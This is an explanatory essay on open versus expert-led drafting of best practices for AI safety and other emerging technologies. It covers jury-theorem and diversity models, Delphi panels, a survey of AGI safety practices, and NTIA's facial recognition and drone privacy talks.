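# Crowd-sourced best practices for AI safety and other emerging technologies

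## What open drafting is and how it differs from expert-led standard setting

Open drafting, also called crowd-sourcing, is a way of writing rules of good practice in which people outside the convening body can contribute text, comment on it or vote on it on their own initiative. The usual alternative is expert-led standard setting, where the drafters are either appointed or invited specialists, or delegates to a standards committee. People use both methods for artificial intelligence (AI) and have tried both in internet engineering, biology, nanotechnology and climate intervention (deliberate attempts to alter the climate). In all these fields, laboratories and firms have to act before anyone has settled what good practice is.

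### From best practice to standard

A best practice is a recommended way of doing something, with no legal force of its own. People use the term loosely and often without defining it. The European Court of Auditors' *Best practice*, an entry in its handbook for auditors, covers both a method that gives better results than the alternatives and a method that has become the usual one. Only the first kind requires evidence, since a method can become usual through habit. A young field may have little evidence and few established habits.

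A code of practice is a set of commitments that organisations can sign or follow, sometimes backed by law. Standards bodies define the term a little more narrowly. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), defines a code of practice as recommending practices or procedures for designing, making, installing, maintaining or using equipment, structures or products. Such a code may be a standard, part of one, or neither. A standard is a document for common and repeated use that its drafters have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

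One piece of advice on AI security passed through all three forms in about two years. The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published it in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with partners in sixteen other countries. The section "Document your data, models and prompts" recommends that organisations record how they create, run and manage their models, datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers).

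The same heading became Principle 8 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code. The advice became "Developers shall document and maintain a clear audit trail", where "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who follows the code. The government added that developers should record at least the source of their training data, such as a web page's address, and when they collected it. If someone later reports data poisoning (the planting of malicious material in training data), developers can then check whether they used the affected page.

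ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, then published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. The audit-trail sentence in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) matches the British code word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the British government will in turn update its code to match the European Standard.

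The sentence did not change between January and December 2025, but a recognised body approved it. The approval did not give it legal force, because a European Standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it.

### Why new fields lack standards

AI has many standards, but few that rest on settled knowledge and that most of the field accepts. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters, and describes firms that do not know which of the many principles, frameworks and standards to follow.

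Under the definition of a standard that HZN reproduces, agreement and approval are enough to make a document a standard, so a committee can issue one in a field with very little consolidated science. An earlier definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976) required a standard to be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". In the later wording, this condition appears only in a note, as something standards "should" satisfy.

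Officials try to hold off on standards where the science is thin. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged that shared practices for testing AI systems and ways of showing where digital content came from were ready for standards, while other topics might need more research to establish a scientific foundation (quoted in ANSI, the American standards federation, 2024).

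Terms are also unsettled. The UK government acknowledges in its code that international frameworks define the AI lifecycle, the sequence of stages from design to retirement, inconsistently. It chose five phases of its own. ETSI kept these and added a note matching them to the different stages in an existing ISO vocabulary. This is workable, but someone now has to keep the two sets of terms aligned.

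Standards can also come too late. In an OECD chapter on governing emerging technologies, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer start from the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life, changing course is easy but the consequences are not yet apparent, and by the time they are, people have invested and change is expensive. They argue that product standards tend to deal only with immediate and measurable effects, or to arrive after the main design decisions.

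It is less clear than the complaint suggests how much of the delay committees cause. The documentation advice took 25 months to go from guideline to European Standard, but ETSI's specification came out about three months after the British code, and the formal adoption procedure lasted from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Committees seem to move quickly when they are given a nearly finished text, though this is only one case, and an uncontentious one. NIST hopes for the same effect from its "Zero Drafts", thorough preliminary drafts that it writes from public input and passes to a standards body. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) lists the aims as wider participation and faster consensus.

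### Who may enter, who holds the pen, who decides

The term "open" is vague unless it is clear which part of a process is open. Three questions are enough to classify most processes: who may take part and in what role, who writes the text and decides which comments change it, and who decides that the text is final. The table gives the typical answers for five kinds of process.

| Type of process | Who may enter | Who holds the pen | Who decides |
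|---|---|---|---|
| Invited expert panel | People the convener picks | The panel or a few of its members | The panel or the convener |
| Committee of national delegates | Delegates from national standards bodies | Editors within the committee | National bodies, by ballot |
| Public consultation on a finished draft | Anyone, as a commenter | The convener's staff | The convener |
| Working group open to all | Anyone, as a participant | Editors from within the group | The group, by rough consensus |
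| Text written and voted on by its contributors | Anyone who signs up | The contributors, usually with some editors | The contributors, by vote |

The convener is the body that starts the process, sets its scope and appoints those who run it. Rough consensus means that the participants have considered and answered every objection, even if some of them remain dissatisfied. The best-known working group that decides this way is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols. Contributors to the OWASP list of security risks in language-model applications have settled its contents partly by voting. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, traditionally use delegate committees. ISO/IEC's *Code of good practice for standardization* (1994) required approval of an international standard by at least 75% of the national bodies casting a vote.

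Real processes often fall between the rows of the table, or move from one row to another. For the British code, anyone could respond to the government's call for views, which ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Respondents asked for guidance on how to carry out the code, but the guide was not drafted openly. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who also co-leads the OWASP list, to write it, and officials reviewed each version. When the text went on to become a European Standard, the decision passed to the national standards organisations. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes their balloting from inside the British government. The ballot was closed, but companies could comment on the draft at an online session held on 6 November 2025 by the AI Standards Hub, a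 British forum.

NIST's Zero Drafts separate the three roles even more sharply. For the first, a set of templates for documenting AI models and datasets, NIST accepted comments from anyone by email until 16 September 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026) has two named authors, Amironesei and Dunietz. The final version goes to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). A commenter can therefore persuade both authors and still have the change rejected later by a committee that the commenter may have no right to join. Outsiders also had a limited part in the earlier choice of topics, when NIST offered four and took up two.

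Some processes described as open still restrict who can join. NIST also runs a consortium on AI measurement with more than 280 member organisations. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that participation is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. That rule is reasonable for a technical body, but it excludes unaffiliated individuals and favours organisations that already have models to contribute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) combined broad participation with appointed drafters, much as the British and American processes did.

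### Knowledge, settlement and compliance

People who disagree about whether open drafting works often have different goals in mind. A convener may want to learn which practices achieve their purpose, to reach a settlement that parties with conflicting interests can accept, or to make the people the text addresses willing to comply with it. The 1976 ISO definition combined the first two by requiring both consolidated science and the general approval of all affected interests. One committee can perhaps supply both in a mature field. Where the science is missing, a committee can still reach a settlement, but readers may mistake it for evidence that the practices work.

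Dutton (2011), in *Networking Distributed Public Expertise*, makes a related distinction between consulting citizens and seeking expertise. A consultation gives every opinion equal standing, whereas someone seeking expertise wants to hear from the few people who know, wherever they live. Dutton thinks the phrase "wisdom of crowds" has misled governments about this difference. He cites the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who argued that pooled judgement beats individual judgement provided that people are unprejudiced and each is more likely than not to be right.

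If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. In a new field, nobody can say with confidence whether contributors are more likely to be right than wrong, and contributors who have all read the same few papers are hardly independent.

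Crowds can do very well when someone can check their answers. *The Open Policymaking Playbook* (Noveck, Harvey and Dinesh, 2019) describes a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming platform, for software that measures how much one DNA string differs from another. The contest offered a $6,000 prize and drew 733 participants from 69 countries, who submitted 89 solutions. Thirty beat the US National Institutes of Health's benchmark, although no participant was an academic or industrial computational biologist. This is strong evidence that an open call can find talent that a panel would have missed. But drafters of a safety practice seldom have such a benchmark, so the result applies only to questions whose answers are easy to test.

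A settlement is different, and the verbs in the British code are a good example. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail, "should" make the documentation available to the companies that run their systems, and "may" show users the log of prompt changes. No experiment could determine where to draw the line between "shall" and "should". That line divides costs and information between developers and their customers, so it matters who helps draw it.

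Approval is a poor proxy for compliance, because someone can support a principle without changing any procedures. In the call for views, 80% of respondents endorsed the UK government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These percentages cover only the people who chose to respond.

### The usual case for each route

Advocates generally claim that open drafting brings breadth, legitimacy and uptake. Breadth is the easiest to test, because one can check the text for things the original drafters missed. The cyber agencies' 2023 guidelines had four phases, ending with operation and maintenance. After its call for views, the UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life, covering the transfer and disposal of models and training data. A good panel might have thought of that too. However, self-selection can limit breadth, because an open call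 tends to draw those with the most time, money or interest at stake. Noveck and colleagues partly concede this when they describe open drafting as suited to people "with the time to invest".

The legitimacy argument for open drafting is that people who live with a rule should have a say in it. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer extend this to technical designs, which they argue constrain people much as laws do and so need some democratic accountability. They also admit that it is hard to say who should take part or whether a lay citizen's input should count as much as an expert user's, and that the answers depend heavily on context. The uptake argument is that people follow rules they helped to write. Noveck and colleagues expect engagement to bring acceptance, and warn of opposition where policymakers ignore public concerns. Testing this would require records of how organisations acted under rules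 they helped to write and under rules that experts wrote alone.

Supporters of expert-led standard setting usually claim that it offers competence, coherence and confidentiality. The claim of competence follows from Condorcet's condition if the convener can tell who is competent, which is uncertain in a young field. Inviting experts also doesn't prevent capture, in which the people a standard is meant to bind control the process that produces it. Of the seventeen organisations that NCSC and CISA thank for contributing to their guidelines, eleven are companies that build or sell AI systems. These companies probably knew the most about the subject, but they also had the most to lose from demanding guidelines.

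When one small group drafts a document, it can keep terms consistent and stop provisions from contradicting each other. This makes the individual document more coherent, but it doesn't reduce the wider confusion that Faveri and colleagues describe, to which expert bodies have contributed many documents.

Confidentiality is perhaps the hardest objection for open drafting to answer. NCSC and CISA want organisations to protect assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities and failure modes, because they can help an attacker. These assessments are also what a drafter of safety rules would most like to read. Everything that people send to NIST about its Zero Draft becomes part of the public record, so a company that knows of an unrepaired weakness has good reason not to describe it there, though it might tell an invited panel that promised secrecy.

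## Deciding which questions to open to a crowd

A convener can open some questions in a document to a crowd and keep others closed. A code of practice for AI developers might contain a list of hazards, a numerical threshold for some precaution and a rule about who bears the cost. People who can help with one of these may have little to add on another. The mathematics of group judgement gives some guidance on which questions suit a crowd, if its assumptions roughly match how drafters work.

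### The jury theorem and shared error

The oldest result is the jury theorem behind Condorcet's argument for pooled judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a version in which a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

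If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter. The 98% given earlier for 101 such voters is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome with at least 51 correct votes. If each of the 101 voters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. On a question where most people are slightly misinformed, a convener would do better to ask one person at random than to hold a vote.

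Voters can fail the independence condition without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and sometimes the same distracting working conditions. If the only published study of a safety test contains an error, those who read it will tend to misjudge the test in the same direction, even if they vote by secret ballot.

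A formula from survey statistics shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that n people estimate something, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). The variance of the group's average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance of one person's estimate. A smaller group of independent people could match that precision, and its size is the effective number:

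effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The first hundred people have an effective number of 9.2, so the next nine hundred add less than one. Twenty people whose errors correlate at only 0.02 have an effective number of 14.5, so they provide more information than the thousand.

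Correlation affects a vote just as much. A majority of 1,000 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is almost certain to be right. If their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the probability falls to about three in four. These numbers are only illustrations, because conveners seldom know the correlation among the people who answer a call for comments. But once a call has drawn plenty of people from one professional community, finding a few who learned the subject elsewhere probably helps more than finding several hundred more from that community.

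Treating votes as independent once their common causes are held fixed repairs the theorem's independence condition but damages its competence condition, because most voters will be wrong when their shared evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension and rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. It defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to judge better, on the assumption that people's competence is a given amount above 50% at least as often as it is the same amount below (55% at least as often as 45%, for example).

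### Whether diversity can make up for ability

Drafters build on each other's work, unlike jurors, who all cast the same kind of vote. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled something closer to drafting and concluded that a team picked at random from a diverse, intelligent population beats a team of its best performers. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent and try to solve a problem, not necessarily in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

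Their main evidence is a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. A ring has 2,000 positions, each with a random value from 1 to 100, and higher values represent better answers. Each simulated problem-solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, tries them in turn, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher value. When none of the three helps, the next solver takes over from the same position, and the group stops once everyone is stuck. Over 1,000 rings, the nine solvers who did best individually reached an average value of 92.53 as a group, while nine randomly chosen solvers reached 94.82. The random group scored higher 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on a given ring tended to share the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

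Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that at least one solver can move on from any lesser answer, and that there is a single best solver. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random draw. Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

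Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction is to require that no two answers have the same value, since otherwise a solver might move to an equally good answer without improving anything. To show that the rest is trivial, she lets the faces of a die stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick a group containing all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. If one instead throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best solvers, one gets fifty copies of the same solver, who sometimes fails. The random group does better because it contains everybody, including the best solver. A real working group cannot contain fifty copies of one person, so the theorem has little to do with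 recruitment.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got similar results, but attributed them to randomness. Groups she put together to have the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the median random group.

Her critics have a good answer to this last point, which is that the measure counts two solvers as completely different if they use the same steps in a different order. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) also defends diversity as the explanation. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomisation.

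The theorem itself has fared less well. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sides with Thompson and lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, including an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. He argues that ability beats diversity under more realistic assumptions that exclude the copies. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but consider the result a weak existence claim that nobody can responsibly use to choose the members of an actual team. They also doubt the simulation. In nearly half of their runs, the members of the random group had all twelve step lengths between them, so the group could try everything. The simulation also uses a ring of random values, which gives an expert nothing to learn.

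Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring positions similar values, so that a solver who did well on one ring tended to do well on the next. Past a certain degree of smoothness, the best performers narrowly beat the random group (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). At another setting, extending the range of possible step lengths from 12 to 24 put the random group ahead again.

Thompson seems to be right about the theorem, and her critics about the simulation. This leaves the fairly modest claim that a group benefits from covering many approaches when nobody knows in advance which will work. Even this requires members to recognise a better answer when they see one. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, call that condition evaluative consensus and admit that it is restrictive. They extended the model to let solvers misunderstand each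 other. Diverse groups still tended to win, but how much they gained depended on the problem and on how the group worked together, and arrangements that helped in one setting did harm in another.

An open call also doesn't draw a random sample, because participants volunteer. A notice on a security mailing list will mostly attract security engineers, who may think as much alike as the members of any invited panel.

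### Asking experts in a structured way

The main alternative to an open call is structured expert elicitation, in which a convener chooses people for their knowledge and collects their judgements by a fixed procedure. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it to reduce the bias that influential individuals introduce when experts meet face to face, according to Dutton. The details vary, but a typical Delphi study goes like this:

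1. The organisers draw up a list of candidate items from the literature and from early consultation, and decide how much agreement an item will need.
2. Each panel member rates every item separately, gives reasons and may propose new items. The other members do not learn who gave which answer.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and the reasons, without names.
4. Members compare their own ratings with the group's and rate the items again, changing their answers if the reasons persuade them.
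5. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers settle. They often hold a meeting to deal with the items still in dispute.

The first round protects members from each other's influence. Later rounds give up some of that independence in return for shared information, and it is hard to tell from the ratings whether a member who moved towards the group average learned something or gave in. Anonymity also doesn't remove influences that members already share, since they may all have trained in the same places.

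CONSORT-AI, a guideline on what researchers should report about clinical trials of AI systems, came out of such a process. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes the process, which began with 29 candidate items. A panel of 103 stakeholders assessed them in a two-stage Delphi survey, 31 people settled the list at a two-day meeting, and 34 people tried out the draft checklist. The final guideline has 14 new items, including a description of how people interact with the system and an analysis of its errors. The procedure is good at cutting down a long list, but the panel's agreement doesn't show whether trial reports improve as a result.

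Gathering expert opinion can take much less effort than this. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Over two weeks in spring 2023, respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), taking a median of 11 minutes. They rated the statements only once, whereas in a Delphi study they would have seen a summary of the answers and rated the statements again. However, 21 people also attended an online workshop.

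On average, 85.2% of respondents supported a given practice and 4.6% opposed it. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The least popular proposal, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, still had an average score of 0.4.

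Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised it, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. If the respondents' errors correlated at 0.1, the 51 respondents would be equivalent to only 8.5 independent ones. At 0.3, which is plausible in a small field, they would be equivalent to about three.

Company employees, whom the practices would bind, had the highest average agreement over the whole list, at 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But on pausing development after detecting dangerous capabilities, employees averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, and on notifying a state body before deployment, employees averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. Neither difference is statistically significant in so small a sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if people find it easier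 to endorse good practice in general than the particular practices that would burden their employer most.

Developers' actions since the survey have also been mixed. Anthropic, one of the companies surveyed, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Commitments to outside scrutiny have increased. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced a plan for third-party audits, but they found no similar statement from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. By September 2026, Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had pledged to match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

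### Matching questions to routes

The case for opening a question to a crowd is strongest when the task is to list hazards, because only one person has to notice a missing hazard for it to be added. If each contributor independently has a chance q of spotting it, the chance that at least one of n contributors does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Twelve experts who each have a 10% chance will find the hazard 72% of the time, while a hundred outsiders with a 2% chance each will find it 87% of the time. Shared blind spots lower both figures. Still, contributors don't need to be right more often than wrong, as they do for a majority vote to be reliable. Someone has to remove duplicates and false alarms from the list.

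The AGI survey shows how incomplete an expert list of practices can be. Its organisers had taken their 50 statements from company practice, published proposals and discussions with colleagues. When they asked what was missing, respondents named another 50 practices, only two of which came from more than one person. In wildlife surveys, statisticians roughly estimate the chance that the next sighting will be a new species from the share of sightings that are of species seen only once. By the same method, the chance that the next suggestion would be a new practice is about nine in ten. The true figure must be lower, since some suggestions were variations on existing statements, but the respondents had clearly not run out of ideas.

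Ranking hazards is closer to the jury's task, and OWASP's contributors have done it by vote for language-model applications. A ranking depends on estimates of how often each hazard occurs and how much damage it does. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes earlier research as showing that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity. The underlying identity, which Romaniega discusses as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, is that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates.

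Suppose three people estimate the yearly number of some kind of incident at 80, 100 and 150, and the true number is 100. Their individual squared errors average 967, and the variance of their estimates is 867. The difference, 100, is the squared error of their average estimate, 110. But adding someone who guesses wildly raises the average individual error as well as the variance, so more diverse estimates don't necessarily make the average more accurate.

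In a new field, most people's estimates probably come from the same few publicised incidents, which reduces the effective number of independent estimates. The theory therefore favours asking a wide range of people who have handled incidents themselves, and collecting each person's ratings before they see anyone else's. A Delphi panel does this well, and a convener can let anyone with relevant experience apply to join. An open show of hands after a public discussion is the worst method, because people have heard each other's views before they vote and nobody has checked whether they are competent to judge.

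For technical thresholds, such as the test score at which a model needs extra safeguards, the evidence favours relying on experts. The same summary of earlier research found that ability tends to matter more than diversity in difficult technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems with low demonstrability, meaning that someone who has the right answer can't easily prove it to the others. In the simulations, too, the best performers win when skill carries over from one problem to the next. An invited group can be small, like the biologists who matched laboratory precautions to estimated risks at Asilomar in 1975. If answers can be tested easily and reliably, however, as they could in the TopCoder contest, there is little reason to restrict who takes part. Even without a test, experts can publish their data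 and calculations so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

Setting many thresholds involves a choice between values. Engineers might estimate how the chance of an accident falls as a safeguard becomes stricter, but they can't determine from their expertise how large a chance other people should have to accept. The technical question and the value question are worth separating before deciding whom to ask.

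The theorems don't support either side on the choice itself. The jury theorem applies only where an answer can be correct or incorrect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether values can be. Hong and Page's model likewise requires everyone to agree on which answers are better. The legitimacy argument for open drafting still applies, since it doesn't depend on people estimating accurately. It favours broad participation, but a large number of volunteers doesn't ensure that, since two thousand replies from one industry don't represent the public any better than twenty do. A convener who wants to know what affected people value should seek them out or draw a sample. Experts can then explain the trade-offs of each choice.

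Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting round a safeguard. The formula that favours openness for listing hazards favours a small group here, because one malicious reader is enough to cause harm. If one reader in 10,000 would misuse a method, the chance that at least one will is about 86% with 20,000 readers and 0.5% with fifty, and vetting the readers lowers it further. In the AGI survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of research on drug-discovery models, which others could misuse to design biochemical weapons.

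These details belong with a small vetted group, but secrecy excludes outsiders who might have noticed what the group missed. A convener can recover some of their help by letting anyone make submissions while restricting who can read them, as software companies do with private reports of security flaws. The public text can then require developers to test for a class of weakness, while the vetted group keeps the working examples and test cases private.

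## Choosing who convenes and who takes part

Whether people turn up and bargain seriously depends partly on who invites them. A company may send its best lawyer to a meeting called by a ministry that could otherwise legislate, but ignore the same invitation from a charity. A civil liberties group may suspect that companies inviting it to a forum care more about the credibility its name adds than about its advice.

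### What each convener brings

| Convener | What it brings | What makes people suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Government department | Attention, public money and the possibility of turning the text into law | Officials may need an agreement whatever it contains, and the next government may drop it |
| Standards body | Settled procedures and recognition abroad | Companies can spare staff for its committees more easily than charities can |
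| Non-profit or university | Some independence and the freedom to start quickly | Its donors and its declared opinions |
| Company consortium | Inside knowledge, money and computing power | Its members write the rules that will bind them |

A government's main asset as a convener is that companies worry about what it will do if the talks fail. This works only when the threat is believable. An agency that cannot regulate, in a country whose legislature seems unlikely to act, can do little more than host and webcast the meetings.

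Companies know more than anyone about how their own systems fail, and a consortium can pool that knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to identify best practices for safety. But companies that consult outsiders tend to do so for commercial reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with the experience of 130 people who work on AI systems. The guidance recommended involving outsiders for reasons such as shifting power towards affected communities, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. The practitioners mostly did it to please customers or comply with rules.

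That study is about building products, and most of its respondents came from a paid online panel, so it is only weak evidence of how a consortium would write a code. Leaving companies out also has a drawback. Kallina and colleagues note that guidance writers often get little input from commercial practice, and that practitioners complain that the guidance is too abstract to use.

### Who can afford to answer an open call

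In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few parties with a lot at stake organise more easily than many parties with a little at stake. Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of ten companies $2 million and save each of five million customers $10. The customers would gain $50 million in total, and the companies would lose $20 million. If taking part properly requires 100 hours of work, worth $5,000, every company has a reason to send someone and no customer does. The convener would then hear objections from all ten companies and nothing from the customers, even though the rule would do more good than harm.

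A charity can speak for customers on a committee, but it has to find the staff. Committee work that takes one day a week for two years adds up to about 90 working days. That is 4% of the working time of a charity with five employees, compared with 0.1% for a company's legal and policy departments with 200 people. The charity also has to pay for travel and, in some national standards bodies, membership. Even reading the existing rules can be expensive, since ISO sells its standards, often for more than 100 Swiss francs each.

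The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that many civil society groups lacked the time, money and technical background to take part in setting European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing those standards worked for companies or consultancies. This figure comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it doesn't show how anyone argued or voted, but it is roughly what Olson's theory predicts.

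Participation also seems to fall quickly as the work gets longer. Kallina and colleagues paid people to complete a survey, which took a median of 22 minutes, and 130 of the 149 who started it gave usable answers. When they invited respondents who had left an email address to an interview of about an hour, only ten took part. Some of the others may have wanted to stay anonymous, but a convener who needs volunteers for months of drafting should still expect to lose most of the people who would fill in a form.

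### The talks on facial recognition

Privacy groups sometimes attend in large numbers and still get none of what they want. This happened in the talks on commercial facial recognition held by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

In February 2012, the Obama administration published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights", a list of principles without legal force. It asked NTIA to bring companies and consumer groups together to turn the principles into codes of conduct. No company had to adopt a code. But if a company publicly promised to follow one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could treat a breach as deception.

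The facial recognition talks began in February 2014. Anyone could attend for free, in Washington or remotely. Participants included several of the best-known American privacy and consumer groups, as well as trade associations such as NetChoice, which represents online businesses, and the International Biometrics & Identification Association. NTIA's staff ran the meetings but left it to the participants to write the text and decide its contents, which they were supposed to do by consensus.

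The privacy groups wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. When the industry side refused to accept this as a general rule, the groups asked about an extreme case. At a meeting on 11 June 2015, they asked whether a company should need consent before identifying, by name, a stranger walking down a public street, and the trade associations would not agree to that either.

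On 16 June, nine groups announced that they were leaving. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Consumer Federation of America and a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school. In a joint statement, they argued that people should be able to walk down a street without being tracked and named by companies they have never heard of. They also pointed out that the industry's position conflicted with laws in Illinois and Texas, which already required companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face for commercial purposes.

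The remaining participants carried on for another year and in June 2016 completed *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, which NTIA published. The document "encourages" companies to tell people about their use of the technology, protect the data and let people control some sharing of it with other firms. It contains no general requirement to ask for consent, the issue on which the talks had broken down.

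The text seems to have had little influence later. Illinois residents sued Facebook under state law, and a court approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. In December 2023, the FTC announced a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance, relying on its general power over unfair practices and on an earlier order against the company. By then Alvaro Bedoya, who had led the Georgetown centre when it walked out, was an FTC commissioner.

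This failure likely occurred because the two sides faced very different consequences if they did not agree. Without a code, companies could go on using facial recognition in most states without asking anyone, so they had no reason to give up something valuable for a voluntary document. By agreeing, the privacy groups would have endorsed a text that permitted what they most opposed. Cost and exclusion do not explain the failure, because entry was free and the privacy groups had been attending for sixteen months.

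Two arguments can be made in the companies' defense, but they support legislation that binds everyone, or a more careful rule. A firm that accepted a consent rule would have been at a disadvantage to competitors that ignored the talks, and a rule written around one alarming example might have restricted harmless uses.

Without taking sides, NTIA could have announced at the start what the government would do if the talks failed, such as proposing its own text. It could also have ruled that a document could not be presented as the product of a multistakeholder process if a whole interest group had left.

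### The talks on drones

NTIA had more success with drones, using much the same method. In February 2015, President Obama asked it to convene talks on privacy in the private and commercial use of drones. The first meeting took place in August 2015, two months after the walkout, and participants announced an agreement in May 2016. Amazon, drone manufacturers' associations and a coalition of news organisations supported it. So did the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the nine groups that had walked out of the other talks.

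The text contains some substantial commitments. Under it, operators should avoid using a drone to deliberately collect personal data where people reasonably expect privacy, without consent or a compelling need. They also should not use such data in decisions about employment or credit without consent. A separate provision lets news organisations follow their own ethical rules.

Several things probably made agreement easier. Commercial drone operators were mostly still waiting for permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, which issued its general rules in June 2016, and many states were passing their own drone laws. Companies such as Amazon needed public acceptance before they could have a drone business, so they had something to lose if no agreement was reached. Drones are also more visible than facial recognition software, and no company's existing revenue depended on filming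 people in their gardens.

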